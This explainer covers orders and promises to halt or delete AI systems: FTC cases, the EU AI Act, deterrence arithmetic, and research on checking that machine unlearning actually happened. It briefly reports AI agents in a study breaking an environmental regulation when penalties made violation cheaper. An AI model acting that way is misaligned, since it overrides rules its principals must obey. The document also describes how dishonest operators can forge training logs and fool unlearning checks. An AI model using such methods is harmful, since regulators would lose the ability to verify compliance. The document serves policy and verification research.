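# Conditional cessation clauses: orders and promises to halt an AI system unless its risks are controlled

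## What a conditional cessation clause is and how it works

A conditional cessation clause is a rule, order or promise that an operator must halt an AI system if it cannot control the system's risks. The operator is whoever the clause binds, which may be the company that developed the system or an organisation that only uses it. Halting can mean no longer using, selling or developing the system. In a typical example, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency for consumer protection and competition, settled in December 2023 with Rite Aid, a drugstore chain that had used facial recognition in hundreds of its stores. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation, a corporation*, Rite Aid must discontinue such technology "if it cannot control potential risks to consumers".

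Similar clauses appear in the orders of privacy and vehicle safety regulators, in the European Union's AI Act, in rules for US government agencies and in the safety policies that AI companies write for themselves. They are still rare in binding law. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. Governments can also stop systems without such a clause, using powers from outside AI law. In June 2026 a US export-control directive led the AI company Anthropic to take two of its most capable models offline, and the company did not fully restore access until 19 days later.

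### Bans, fines and deletion orders

Regulators can also impose measures that apply whether or not a system's risks are controlled. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), from the Rite Aid case, contains two of these alongside a conditional clause. It bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years, and no improvement in the technology shortens the ban. It also gave Rite Aid 45 days to delete the photos and videos it had gathered for facial recognition, together with any models or algorithms derived from them, and to confirm the deletion under oath, regardless of what the company did next.

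The conditional clause in the same document covers a wider class of biometric surveillance systems. Rite Aid may run such a system as long as it has sound evidence of the system's accuracy and addresses the risks it finds. Otherwise, it must switch the system off.

A fine differs from all of these because the company can pay it and keep operating. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken an earlier FTC privacy order. The settlement also added many new duties (FTC, 2019), but the social network kept running.

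A conditional clause allows a useful system to keep running if the operator can make it safe, and gives the operator a reason to try. But it requires somebody to decide whether the risks are under control.

### Who writes and enforces the clauses

The FTC relies mainly on a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, which covers AI like anything else a company sells or uses. It may issue a complaint once it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law (FTC, 2025). The company can contest the complaint before an administrative law judge, then before the commissioners and finally in a federal court of appeals. If it settles instead, it signs a consent agreement, accepts a binding order and gives up its right to judicial review, without admitting liability. The FTC normally takes public comments for 30 days before it decides whether to make the order final.

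A company that agrees to an FTC consent order waives judicial review, so judges seldom rule on whether the FTC could have imposed the same terms on an unwilling company. A conditional clause in such an order is therefore weak evidence of what the agency could win at trial.

In the European Union, market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, are largely responsible for enforcing the AI Act. They can demand withdrawal, which keeps a system from reaching more customers, or recall, which applies to systems customers already have. Data protection authorities enforce privacy law. They have no general mandate to judge whether an AI system is safe, but they can order a company to stop processing personal data. If the order covers what users type into a chatbot, the company cannot offer the chatbot to those users.

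Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general models, write clauses for themselves, called if-then commitments. The company promises that if a model reaches a specified level of dangerous ability, the company will have specified safeguards in place or stop work.

### The working parts

Perez analyses any stop along four dimensions: what can technically be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. Comparing legal texts requires finer categories, because clauses that look alike often differ in a single detail that determines whether anything ever stops.

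The trigger is the finding or event that obliges the operator to act. Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a market surveillance authority with "sufficient reason" to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. Suspicion alone does not halt the system, but if the evaluation shows that it breaks the Act's rules, the authority must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it.

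Clauses also differ in the proof they require. Rite Aid must stop using a system if it lacks reliable scientific evidence that the system's results are likely to be accurate. Under this design, an operator that has run no tests is already in breach. Under Article 79, the authority must reach a finding before it can demand anything, so an untested system can stay on the market until then.

Someone has to decide whether the risks are controlled. Rite Aid makes the first assessment of its own systems, while Article 79 assigns the assessment to a public authority. In a developer's safety policy, the decision is usually left to the developer, which also wrote the clause and stands to lose money by applying it.

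The clause may also specify the evidence that the judge must consider. Rite Aid's tests must reproduce the conditions in which the company uses a system and measure whether error rates vary with characteristics such as race, sex or age. The company must also consider customers' complaints. Without such terms, an operator could satisfy the clause with a laboratory test on good photographs.

A clause's scope defines what must stop and for whom. The effect can be broader than the wording. The directive of June 2026 barred only foreign nationals from Anthropic's two models, but the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

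Deadlines vary widely. Article 79 allows an operator at most 15 working days, or less if the authority or another EU product law sets a shorter period. The Rite Aid clause gives no number of days for the stop. It requires the company to eliminate risks in a "timely" way, although the same document sets a 45-day deadline for deleting photographs.

Verification lets an outsider learn whether the operator obeyed. The form that takes the least work is a sworn statement. The 2019 Facebook order goes further by requiring an outside professional, called a third-party assessor, to examine the company's privacy programme every two years. The assessor must gather and test facts independently and may not rely mainly on management's assertions.

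Cessation clauses also differ in the penalty for breaking them. The heaviest fines under the AI Act reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue, according to *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), while a developer's promise may carry no legal penalty of its own.

The last part is the exit condition, which is what the operator must show before the system may run again. Anthropic's models came back in stages after the company trained a classifier, a filter that blocked the demonstrated method of getting around the models' safeguards. Nobody had published that condition in advance. Lawmakers neglect the exit condition more than any other part, and none of Perez's forty instruments fully states when operation may resume.

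### What happens when a company breaches an FTC order

The consequences of violating an order depend on whether it came from the FTC alone or from a court. A company that violates a final FTC order owes a civil penalty for each violation. A federal district court sets the amount and can also issue injunctions. The maximum is $53,088 per violation, according to the eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). The maximum normally rises each year with inflation, but Vought (2026) told agencies in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* to keep the 2025 levels, because a government shutdown had prevented statisticians from producing the price data needed for the adjustment.

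That ceiling applies to each violation, so even a large company could face a substantial penalty if there are many. When a company keeps disobeying an order, each day counts as a separate offence, according to Mondaq's *Show Me the Money*. A full year of running a forbidden system would then cost at most about $19.4 million. Counting by affected customer could give a far higher total. In 2019 the ceiling was $42,530, so Facebook's $5 billion penalty was equivalent to nearly 118,000 violations at the full rate. Much of an FTC order's deterrent effect therefore depends on whether an operator that fails to stop has committed one continuing breach or thousands of separate ones, which a conditional clause may leave open.

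Where a court issued the order, the FTC can ask it to hold the company in contempt. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2021), the agency must then show by clear and convincing evidence that the order was valid, that it was clear and unambiguous, and that the accused party was able to comply. An outright ban easily meets the clarity requirement, but a company can more readily argue that a duty to stop when risks are "substantial" and fixes are not "timely" is ambiguous.

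A contempt case from outside AI shows that enforcing an order can take years and end in a much smaller penalty than the regulator sought. In 2015 Cliq, a payment processor, accepted a court order meant to keep it from enabling fraud. In January 2026 the FTC asked the court to impose at least $52.9 million, permanently ban two executives from payment processing, and appoint a receiver to supervise the firm. In May, eleven years after the original order, the court found Cliq and both executives in contempt and imposed $6.5 million (FTC, 2026), about an eighth of what the agency had sought.

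The FTC can also reopen one of its own orders and seek stricter terms. For a conditional clause, this may matter more than financial penalties, because the agency could replace a vague trigger with a precise one or replace the whole clause with a ban.

### When it pays to keep running

Suppose that an operator looks only at money. Let B be the benefit of running the system after the clause required a stop, S the sanction, and q the chance that the authorities both discover the breach and punish it. On average, running on costs the operator q times S. It therefore keeps the system running when

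B > q × S.

Suppose an operator gains B = $10 million by ignoring the clause, and the sanction S is $50 million. If the probability q of being sanctioned is 10%, the expected sanction is $5 million, so the operator comes out $5 million ahead by ignoring the clause. The operator breaks even when q equals B/S, here 20%, and above that stopping is more profitable. A regulator that could not raise q beyond 10% would need a sanction of more than $100 million to make stopping more profitable.

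A sanction of five times the benefit has precedent. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, Chopra (2019) recalled that the FTC's 2012 penalty against Google was more than five times the company's unjust gains. Chopra, then one of the FTC's five commissioners, voted against the Facebook settlement partly because its supporters had offered no comparable analysis of Facebook's gains. "Breaking the law has to be riskier than following it," Chopra wrote. In the model, even a very large penalty fails to deter if B is large enough or q is small enough.

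*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) does a similar calculation and finds a stronger incentive to comply. In its example, based on Indian data protection law, a company can save 100 million rupees a year by skipping safeguards, but runs a 15% chance of incurring both a fine of 2.5 billion and a reputational loss of 1 billion. The expected loss is 525 million rupees, more than five times the saving, and the company would comply even if the chance were only 3%. But this company saves only the cost of safeguards, whereas a stop clause can require an operator to give up all the income from a system. If that income were 1 billion rupees, the break-even chance would rise to about 29%, well above the 15% assumed. Clauses that require a halt therefore need much better detection, or much heavier sanctions, than clauses that require paperwork and testing.

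Breaches of a conditional clause are also harder to detect. A regulator must prove that the system was running, which would be enough under a ban, and also that its risks were out of control at the time. The best evidence of that is usually in the operator's own test results and complaint files. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) points out that the burden of proving non-compliance rests with the regulator, which gives AI providers considerable room to evade. Even honest tests are noisy, so a model that fails on one sample of evidence may pass on another.

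In the Facebook investigation, for example, Chopra thought the company's answers were inconsistent and its document production possibly incomplete, and he said it resisted handing over files from its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The FTC still found strong evidence of violations, but Chopra concluded that the agency had only a limited view of their extent.

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models this problem formally. An AI vendor chooses how easy its system is to audit and how much to spend on reducing harm. Easier auditing costs money and makes punishment more likely, so the vendor provides only the minimum that its customers or the rules require, and spends less on safety than would be best for society. In the paper's worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. With customers locked in and no independent audits, it falls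 only to 37%. Making it easier for customers to switch vendors lowers it to 27%, and adding strong independent audit rights lowers it to zero. The numbers are illustrative and not calibrated to any real market, but the mechanism seems right for conditional clauses, where q is partly the operator's own choice.

Audits help only if the auditor is really independent. Facebook's earlier order also required outside assessments, but the violations continued while the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers was carrying out the assessments. The 2019 rule against relying on management's word looks like an attempt to fix that failure.

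The model leaves out several other reasons for an operator to obey a stop. An operator that ignores one may lose customers, and people harmed by its system may sue. Burnat and Davidson argue that liability tied directly to harm has an advantage over regulatory fines, because it gives the vendor a reason to act even when the regulator cannot see inside the system. Executives may also face personal penalties, which a company-level calculation misses. Under the 2019 order, Zuckerberg must personally certify Facebook's compliance, and a false certification can bring civil and criminal penalties. Chopra objected that the same settlement gave officers and directors immunity for their part in the earlier failures.

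Some operators will stop simply because they think they should. Penalties for disobedience may even weaken that motive, although the most direct recent evidence concerns AI models rather than company boards. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) gave twelve models a purchasing task in which suppliers that complied with an environmental regulation cost nearly twice as much as those that did not. Specifying a penalty could turn the legal duty into a cost-benefit calculation that favoured violation. Under identical conditions, the models' compliance rates differed by up to 46 percentage points, and some models treated the regulation as binding however it was worded.

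## From 2019: FTC orders to delete AI models

Algorithmic disgorgement is an order to delete models or algorithms because they derive from unlawful conduct, usually unlawful data collection. The FTC first used it in 2019, four years before the Rite Aid settlement. Before 2019, a company that broke data collection rules could expect to delete the data and perhaps pay a fine, but it kept whatever it had built with the data (Goland 2024, *Algorithmic Disgorgement*). Machine learning made this a serious gap, because a trained model still works after its training data is deleted.

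### Cambridge Analytica

*The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces the remedy to the FTC's case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The FTC accused the firm of harvesting personal information from Facebook users while falsely telling them that it collected nothing that could identify them. The firm then used the data to train algorithms for targeting political and commercial advertisements.

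The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 required the company to delete the data and everything it had made even partly from that data, such as algorithms and equations. The order took effect 60 days after the FTC served it, and the company then had ten days to complete the deletion. Within 30 days of the effective date, it had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It also had to name everyone with whom it had shared the data or anything derived from it, and could never again benefit from either.

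Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and, according to the Benton Institute, did not respond to the complaint or the motion for judgment against it. The wording that later orders adapted therefore comes from an uncontested case against a bankrupt firm.

On July 24, 2019, the FTC had already provisionally accepted similar settlements with Alexander Nix, the firm's former chief executive, and Aleksandr Kogan, who had developed the app that collected the data. Both agreed to destroy the data and the algorithms derived from it. The $5 billion Facebook settlement, announced the same day, let Facebook keep its facial recognition technology.

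### Chopra's complaint and the Everalbum order

Commissioner Chopra opposed the Facebook settlement and, six weeks later, a settlement with Google over YouTube's collection of children's data without parental consent. The FTC approved both by three votes to two. In the YouTube dissent, which Wilf-Townsend quotes, Chopra objected that the fine did not remove the value that "ill-gotten data" had added to YouTube's predictive algorithm. By Chopra's analysis, Google gained more than it paid.

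In January 2021, the FTC reached a settlement with Everalbum, the developer of the photo storage app Ever. According to EPIC's *FTC Orders Photo App to Delete Algorithms Built on Personal Data* (2021), a notice from a privacy advocacy group, Everalbum had promised not to apply facial recognition to users' photos unless they turned the feature on. The FTC alleged that only some users, including those in Illinois and Texas, had that choice, and that the company kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Everalbum used the photos to improve facial recognition technology that it sold to other businesses under the name Paravision.

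*Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2021) welcomed the settlement as "an important course correction" because it made the company give up what it had gained by deception. The law firm Weil (2021) compared the settlement to the "fruit of the poisonous tree" doctrine, under which American courts exclude evidence police obtained through an unlawful search.

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. The company had 90 days to delete face embeddings, the strings of numbers that a system uses to represent faces, unless the user gave express consent by then. It also had 90 days to delete any "Affected Work Product", meaning models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users. This definition went further than the alleged wrong because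 it included data from users who had been given a real choice. Later consent could exempt an embedding from deletion, but not a model.

Everalbum had to send the FTC a sworn statement for each deletion. It could keep material that a court or another law required it to preserve, but had to describe what it was keeping and why. The FTC could also demand records on ten days' notice, interview employees who agreed to talk, and pose as a customer. These powers were enough for a real investigation, but the order did not require one and named no outside assessor.

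Everalbum changed its name to Paravision in September 2021. In its compliance report a year after the order, Paravision told the FTC that it had submitted on time the required statements confirming all three deletions. It also said that the technology it was selling had not been trained on Ever users' data, but on images from public datasets, consenting employees and foreign suppliers contractually required to obtain consent. The company had closed the Ever app in September 2020, before the settlement, but still advertised its face recognition as among the highest ranked in the world.

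The report is the company's own sworn statement, and it is the best public evidence that a company carried out an early deletion order. It is public only because the World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group that had asked for such reports for years, requested it during the settlement's comment period. Otherwise, outsiders would have had to file a freedom of information request. Researchers have since worked on technical ways to check whether a model has actually been deleted.

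The report also suggests that a company can survive having to delete its models. Paravision had to delete models but kept its staff, its customers and the right to train replacements on lawfully obtained images.

### From Kurbo to the data brokers

In March 2022 the FTC applied the remedy to children's data. It charged WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo with collecting information about children through a weight-loss app in breach of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, the federal law that requires parental consent. The settlement copied the Everalbum definition of affected work product almost word for word. This time a federal court entered the order, so violating it could lead to contempt proceedings.

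Two more court orders followed in June 2023. Edmodo, an education technology company, had allegedly broken the same children's privacy law, affecting pupils as young as kindergarten age, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. One order required the company to delete any models or algorithms it had developed with the unlawfully obtained information.

The FTC charged Ring, Amazon's home camera company, over its handling of customers' videos. It ordered Ring to delete the recordings and any models or algorithms developed from reviewing and annotating them. But Ring could keep the models and algorithms if deleting them was "technically infeasible", an exception that Everalbum did not have. Erasing a model file is easy, so the exception presumably concerns models already built into other software. Ring could use the exception to avoid deletion, and it knows far more than the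 FTC about what is feasible.

The FTC did not always require companies to delete their models. In another 2023 case, it accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant to train speech recognition, and of misleading parents about deletion. Amazon had to stop using recordings for training once the law required their deletion, but it kept the models it had already trained. The order restricted only future training, so Wilf-Townsend is right not to count it as a model deletion order, though some commentators do. Chopra had complained in 2019 about this difference between restricting future training and deleting existing models.

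In 2024 the FTC applied the remedy well beyond cases about photographs and children. Besides the Rite Aid order, it obtained deletion orders against X-Mode, a location data broker, and Avast, a security software company. Avast had sold its users' browsing data after promising that its products would block online tracking. Avast paid $16.5 million and had to delete models, algorithms and software based on the data. On January 13, 2025, two more data companies, Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics, received orders with similar language. Four days later the FTC settled with Cognosphere, a video game company, over children's data and other matters, apparently without seeking model deletion.

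The January orders are the latest in Wilf-Townsend's survey and came a week before the change of administration, so the survey does not show whether the present FTC still uses the remedy. Margot Kaminski, a law professor reviewing the scholarship for Jotwell in September 2025, associated its regular use with the Biden-era FTC. Most of the orders do date from those years, but the first ones, the Cambridge Analytica order and the Everalbum settlement, came during the first Trump administration under a Republican chair, Joseph Simons. No change in the law has since taken the remedy away from the agency.

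### Requests from states and private plaintiffs

State governments and private litigants have also asked for deletion. Texas sought it in a suit accusing Meta of violating the state's biometric privacy law. State attorneys general may ask for it more often in future. Their offices contributed to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing Technology Remedies* (2026), a guide for litigators and courts dealing with harms from social media and AI chatbots. The guide recommends data deletion and disgorgement, among other remedies.

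The most ambitious request is in the *New York Times*'s 2023 copyright suit against OpenAI. The newspaper asked the court to destroy every GPT model, and any other large language model, that incorporates its articles. By February 2024, the law professor Pamela Samuelson had counted sixteen copyright complaints against generative AI companies, four of which explicitly requested the destruction of models.

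These plaintiffs can rely on firmer statutory text than the FTC can. Under the Copyright Act, courts "may order the destruction" of articles that could be used to reproduce unlawful copies. A model that can output a newspaper story nearly verbatim plausibly qualifies. But "may" leaves the decision to the judge, who would normally consider whether the plaintiff has suffered an irreparable injury, whether money would be inadequate, which side would suffer more from the decision, and what would serve the public.

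No FTC statute mentions model deletion. Rebecca Slaughter, another of the agency's commissioners, based the remedy on its power to order relief reasonably tailored to a violation. When Wilf-Townsend's article appeared in 2025, no company had challenged that reading and no court had ruled on it. In *AMG Capital Management* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the provision the FTC uses to seek injunctions does not let it recover past profits. Wilf-Townsend thinks the ruling still allows deletion, because deletion takes no money and only prevents future use of the model. The name "disgorgement" is a legal liability for the agency because it links deletion to the recovery of profits that the Court disallowed.

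Kaminski suspects that the ruling also explains the remedy's popularity, since commissioners were building a new enforcement tool as they lost an old one. This may explain why the orders came faster after 2021, but not how the remedy began, because the FTC had already settled with Everalbum when the Court ruled.

### The case for taking the model

Slaughter defends the remedy by arguing that a company that collects data illegally should not profit from the data or from any algorithm it develops with them. Hutson and Winters (2022), in *America's Next "Stop Model!"*, likewise see deletion as a deterrent that would make companies track where their data came from. If a company may keep the model, it has largely got what it wanted from the violation, since companies usually want data to build something. It can even use the old model to help train a new one, for instance by generating synthetic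 examples.

Tiffany Li, a law professor, gave the argument a second basis in *Algorithmic Destruction* (2022). Li used the term "algorithmic shadow" for what data leave behind in a model, which persists after the company erases the originals. Sometimes the shadow is a literal copy of the data. Google researchers extracted more than 10,000 memorised training examples from ChatGPT, and names and addresses have been extracted from such models. More often, the model can still infer things such as a person's health or sexual orientation, even for people whose data it never contained. Deleting only the data prevents neither harm. Li proposed making algorithmic destruction a right under privacy law, and accepted the burden on companies because the risk of having to destroy a model would make them more careful.

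A large enough fine could deter companies as effectively as deletion, but someone must work out the right amount, and the company can keep using the model after paying. Deletion doesn't require that calculation, because the company loses the model whatever it is worth.

Wilf-Townsend accepts these advantages but objects to what the article calls a "no bad bytes" rule. Because the orders cover models derived from unlawful data "in whole or in part", one unlawful photograph among a billion would be enough to require a model's deletion. The FTC need not show that the photograph contributed to the model's value or to any harm, or that the company knew about it. Traditional disgorgement requires a causal link and an amount proportionate to the gain. If private plaintiffs could use the rule, a small claim could threaten the whole company, giving them enormous leverage in settlement talks. *Ordering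 Model Deletion*, an earlier workshop paper (Wilf-Townsend, 2024), named the *New York Times* case as one where deletion would probably be disproportionate and contrary to law.

A small extension of the earlier deterrence model helps to compare the two positions. Let V be the value of a finished model, s the share of that value that comes from unlawful data, and q the chance that a regulator discovers the violation and orders deletion. A company that uses only lawful data ends up with a model worth (1 − s)V. One that adds the unlawful data has, on average, (1 − q)V. If nothing else differs between them, breaking the law pays whenever

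q < s.

If a specialised model is worth $10 million and owes 80% of that value to unlawful data, the company gains $8 million from the violation. A 10% chance of a deletion order creates an expected loss of only $1 million, so deletion alone does not deter the violation. The regulator would have to add a fine of more than $70 million to the order. If a general model is worth $10 billion and owes 1% of that value to unlawful data, even a 2% chance of deletion is enough to deter the violation, because the expected loss is $200 million and the gain is $100 million. But a company that broke the law anyway and had to delete the model would lose a hundred times what it had gained.

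Wilf-Townsend concedes that the models in the early FTC cases probably owed much or all of their value to the unlawful data, so deleting them was arguably proportionate. By the same reasoning, deletion in those cases needed to come with a fine, and Everalbum paid none. Chopra regretted this and blamed the commission for never turning its precedents on deceptive data practices into a formal rule, which it needed in order to seek penalties for a first offence. The large language models now at issue in the copyright cases are at the other extreme, so Wilf-Townsend's objection is much stronger for them.

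Wilf-Townsend proposes a test that starts with how much of a model's value comes from unlawful data. If the share is small, a court could still order deletion after considering how culpable the company was, who would suffer and whether a narrower remedy would do. Fine-tuning (further training to change a model's behaviour), filters on its output and machine unlearning are possible alternatives. Kaminski objects in a Jotwell review that asking judges to value a model's ingredients brings back the calculation that deletion was supposed to avoid. That calculation seems worthwhile for a model with millions of users, but unnecessary for one that a company built almost entirely from data it had no right to hold.

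### Punishing a wrong or recalling a product

*Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a forthcoming article by Christina Lee, a legal scholar at George Washington University, argues that the FTC has been using two remedies under one name. According to Kaminski's account of the article, data-based deletion concerns where a model came from and aims to deny a wrongdoer its profit, while use-based deletion concerns what a model does to people and resembles a product recall. A recall requires "a pattern of hazardous defect" in normal or foreseeable use, but no proof of bad intent or even of wrongdoing.

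Lee says the change came with the Rite Aid case, in which the FTC alleged unfair use of facial recognition, whereas earlier cases concerned how a company obtained or kept its data (Frazier and Lee 2026, *Scaling Laws*). Rite Aid also had to instruct third parties that had received its data to delete models trained on that data.

On the data-based view, a company that stole the photographs must delete its model even if the model is accurate and harmless. On the use-based view, the company could keep that model, but it would have to delete a dangerous one even if every photograph came with written consent. If the FTC does not state which principle an order follows, the company has little idea how it could have avoided the order.

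Lee's more practical criticism is that both kinds of deletion often miss their target, because several organisations usually share responsibility for an AI system. One may gather the data, another train a general model, a third adapt it and a fourth use it on the public. Suppose a shop misuses a face recognition service it rents. Ordering the shop to delete its copy leaves the vendor's model intact, even though the vendor may have tested it badly. Ordering the vendor to delete the model instead deprives every other customer of the service, including responsible ones. The damage would be far greater with a foundation model, a general model on which many other companies build their products. Lee would still allow deletion for egregious offences or very large potential harms, but expects most cases to fall short of that.

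This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the early orders. Everalbum gathered the photographs, trained the models and sold the results, so deletion penalized the company that had allegedly deceived people. Its business customers may have had to switch to a new version, but the company could supply one. Lee's objection is stronger when the remedy is applied to companies that share a model with thousands of others than when it is applied to companies that build one for a single purpose.

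### How deletion relates to a conditional stop

A deletion order is based on how a company obtained its data or what its system has done. The company cannot satisfy it by making the model more accurate, adding safeguards or passing an independent test. A conditional clause, at least in principle, lets the company resume using the system once the risks are under control.

Deletion can nevertheless make a conditional clause more effective. An operator that only has to switch a system off loses income during the stop but keeps the model, and may carry on in the hope that the regulator will not notice. It has more to lose if a breach could also lead to the model's deletion. A deletion order with a fixed deadline is also as clear as an outright ban, which makes it easier to enforce through contempt.

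The threat of deletion gives an operator a reason to repair its model only while it can still avoid losing it. A wrongful deletion is also harder to correct than a wrongful suspension, which the regulator can lift, because the company must pay to train another model. The closest thing to an exit condition in the Everalbum order applied to future models. The company could train these on users' faces if it clearly told users what it was doing and obtained their express consent.

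Lee describes product recalls as escalating from warning labels and minor repairs to ending production and refunding customers. A regulator taking this middle course would first let an operator try to repair a harmful system, and would order deletion only if the repair failed.

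## 2021 to 2026: Research on checking that a model is gone

Deletion orders mostly rely on the operator's word. Paravision confirmed its deletions in sworn statements, and the Rite Aid order required the same kind of proof. Since 2021, computer scientists have studied what an outsider could establish without trusting the operator. The answer depends on what the operator claims to have done.

When an operator claims to have destroyed a model's files, an inspector can determine whether a known server or backup still holds them. Finding one copy would disprove the claim, but an inspector who finds none can't rule out a copy elsewhere. Access logs, backup records and interviews with engineers can make a hidden copy seem less likely.

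If the operator says it retrained the model without the forbidden data, the relevant evidence is the new training set, the code and a record of the training run, preferably detailed enough for an auditor to repeat part of the run.

A company that wants to keep its model may instead claim to have used machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. An auditor then has no file to look for, and Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *Governing AI Forgetting* that ordinary data deletion can be checked with certainty but unlearning only probabilistically.

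### Exact and approximate unlearning

A developer usually starts training from random weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and shuffles the data, so repeating the same procedure on the same data produces a different model. Definitions of unlearning therefore compare probability distributions over models. Unlearning is exact if the resulting model has the same distribution as a model retrained from scratch without the data to be unlearned.

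Retraining from scratch meets this definition automatically. Another method, which needs less computation, splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers, so that a deletion request requires retraining only one model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers cannot add this structure to an existing model such as Meta's Llama 3 405B, and that full retraining is often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models.

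Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights and tolerates some difference from retraining. In the formal version, which Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, use, let U be the unlearned model and R a model from a reference procedure that never used the data, such as retraining. For every set A of possible models,

Pr[U in A] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R in A] + δ,

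and the same must hold with U and R exchanged. If ε and δ are both zero, unlearning is exact. A larger ε permits a larger difference, and δ is a small allowance for cases in which the guarantee fails.

The formula also limits what an auditor can detect. Let A be the set of models that the auditor's test would flag as not retrained. Pr[R in A] is then the false alarm rate, the chance of flagging a model that was retrained. If that rate is 5% and δ is negligible, the test can flag an unlearned model with ε = 0.1 at most 5.5% of the time, and one with ε = 1 at most 13.6% of the time. With a small enough ε, even the best test does little better than flagging models at random. This is intended, because the definition aims to make the model indistinguishable from one that never used the data. But the auditor cannot determine ε from the model alone, and has to check whether the operator ran a method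 with that guarantee.

### Why the weights cannot prove unlearning

Thudi, Jia and colleagues proved the most influential negative result in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021). Neural networks usually learn in small steps. At each step, the training program computes a change to the weights from each example in a batch, then applies the average change. Different batches can have almost the same average. Thudi and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, training without a particular record can therefore produce the same weights as training with it, to within any tolerance an auditor chooses. This means the weights alone cannot prove that the operator left the record out.

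Their analogy is a Lego castle built with bricks borrowed from friends. If two friends lent identical bricks, nobody can tell from the castle whose brick is in it.

Training logs have the same problem. An auditor can repeat the logged steps and check that they produce the recorded weights, but this shows only that the run could have happened. In experiments with a small network that reads handwritten digits, Thudi and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could produce a plausible log for training that never took place. They concluded that the only claim an operator can credibly make about unlearning is to have run a particular algorithm designed for outsiders to audit.

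This limit on proof matters most when the operator is dishonest. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) found that, under mild assumptions, substitute data with the same effect are vanishingly rare unless somebody engineers them, so an honest company's log is unlikely to be ambiguous. But most deletion orders have gone to companies that regulators accused of deceiving people.

The argument also allows for incriminating evidence. A model that reproduces a long, distinctive document word for word has almost certainly trained on it or on a copy. An auditor may therefore be able to detect a violation from the model alone, but cannot confirm compliance that way.

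### Tests of unlearning methods

Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested unlearning methods by running them many times on a set of labelled images and the text of Shakespeare. In each run, they trained a model on randomly chosen batches of data, applied the method to make the model forget those batches, and then tried to tell them from batches the model had never seen. After perfect unlearning, they could only have guessed. They converted their success rate into a lower bound on ε.

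For methods with a mathematical guarantee, the audit found very small lower bounds on ε, consistent with the guarantee. For methods without one, the bounds often exceeded 50 or 60. Since e^50 is about 5 × 10^21, an ε that large gives no useful guarantee. The audit can refute a claim of unlearning but can't confirm one, because a better test might raise a low bound. To repeat the audit, a regulator would need the operator's training code and enough computing power for many runs.

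A language model can appear to have lost information that it still contains. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that gave nonsensical answers to questions about people's postcodes and scored 100% for forgetting, yet the researchers recovered 97% of the "forgotten" postcodes from it. Bogen and colleagues explain that this happens because most unlearning methods for generative AI suppress certain outputs and don't attempt to remove what the training data contributed.

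Outputs can also wrongly suggest that a model was trained on unlicensed material. Bogen and colleagues cite CommonCanvas, an image generator that could draw Mickey Mouse on request even though its developers used no unlicensed copyrighted images of the character. It had learned his appearance from personal photographs that happened to include him.

In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) found that a dishonest provider could get about 97% of deceptive submissions past checks that look only at a model's outputs. They built a verifier that compares the internal activity of the original and supposedly unlearned models, both on the data to be forgotten and on similar data that the provider may keep. It was right 98.9% of the time for requests to forget a whole category, such as one person's face, and 94.9% for requests to forget individual images. It rejected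 more than 99% of the deceptive submissions.

These are the best recent results for a general check, but they come from image classifiers far smaller than a modern chatbot. The method also assumes that the model submitted for inspection is the one the operator runs for customers. It requires the original model for comparison, so if an order makes the operator delete that model, an assessor would have to keep a copy.

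Even perfect unlearning might not satisfy the law. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that copying data without permission is a completed wrong that no later change to the model can undo, just as a thief who returns the goods has still stolen them. They assume that unauthorised training infringes copyright, which is disputed. Their argument is stronger on liability than on remedies, because a court can find that a company broke the law and still accept unlearning as a proportionate response, as Wilf-Townsend proposes. But an order like Everalbum's, to delete any model developed "in whole or in part" with certain data, requires more than unlearning.

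### Tests for training data

An auditor who suspects that a running model still depends on forbidden data can use a membership inference test, which estimates whether a given record was in the training set. These tests work because models tend to make smaller errors on examples they have trained on. The most powerful tests involve training many reference models, some with the record and some without, and checking which group the suspect model resembles.

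For legal purposes, average accuracy is a poor measure of a test that checks whether a record was used to train a model. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued that researchers should report how many training records a test identifies at a very low false alarm rate, such as 0.1%. They found that most earlier tests did badly by that standard.

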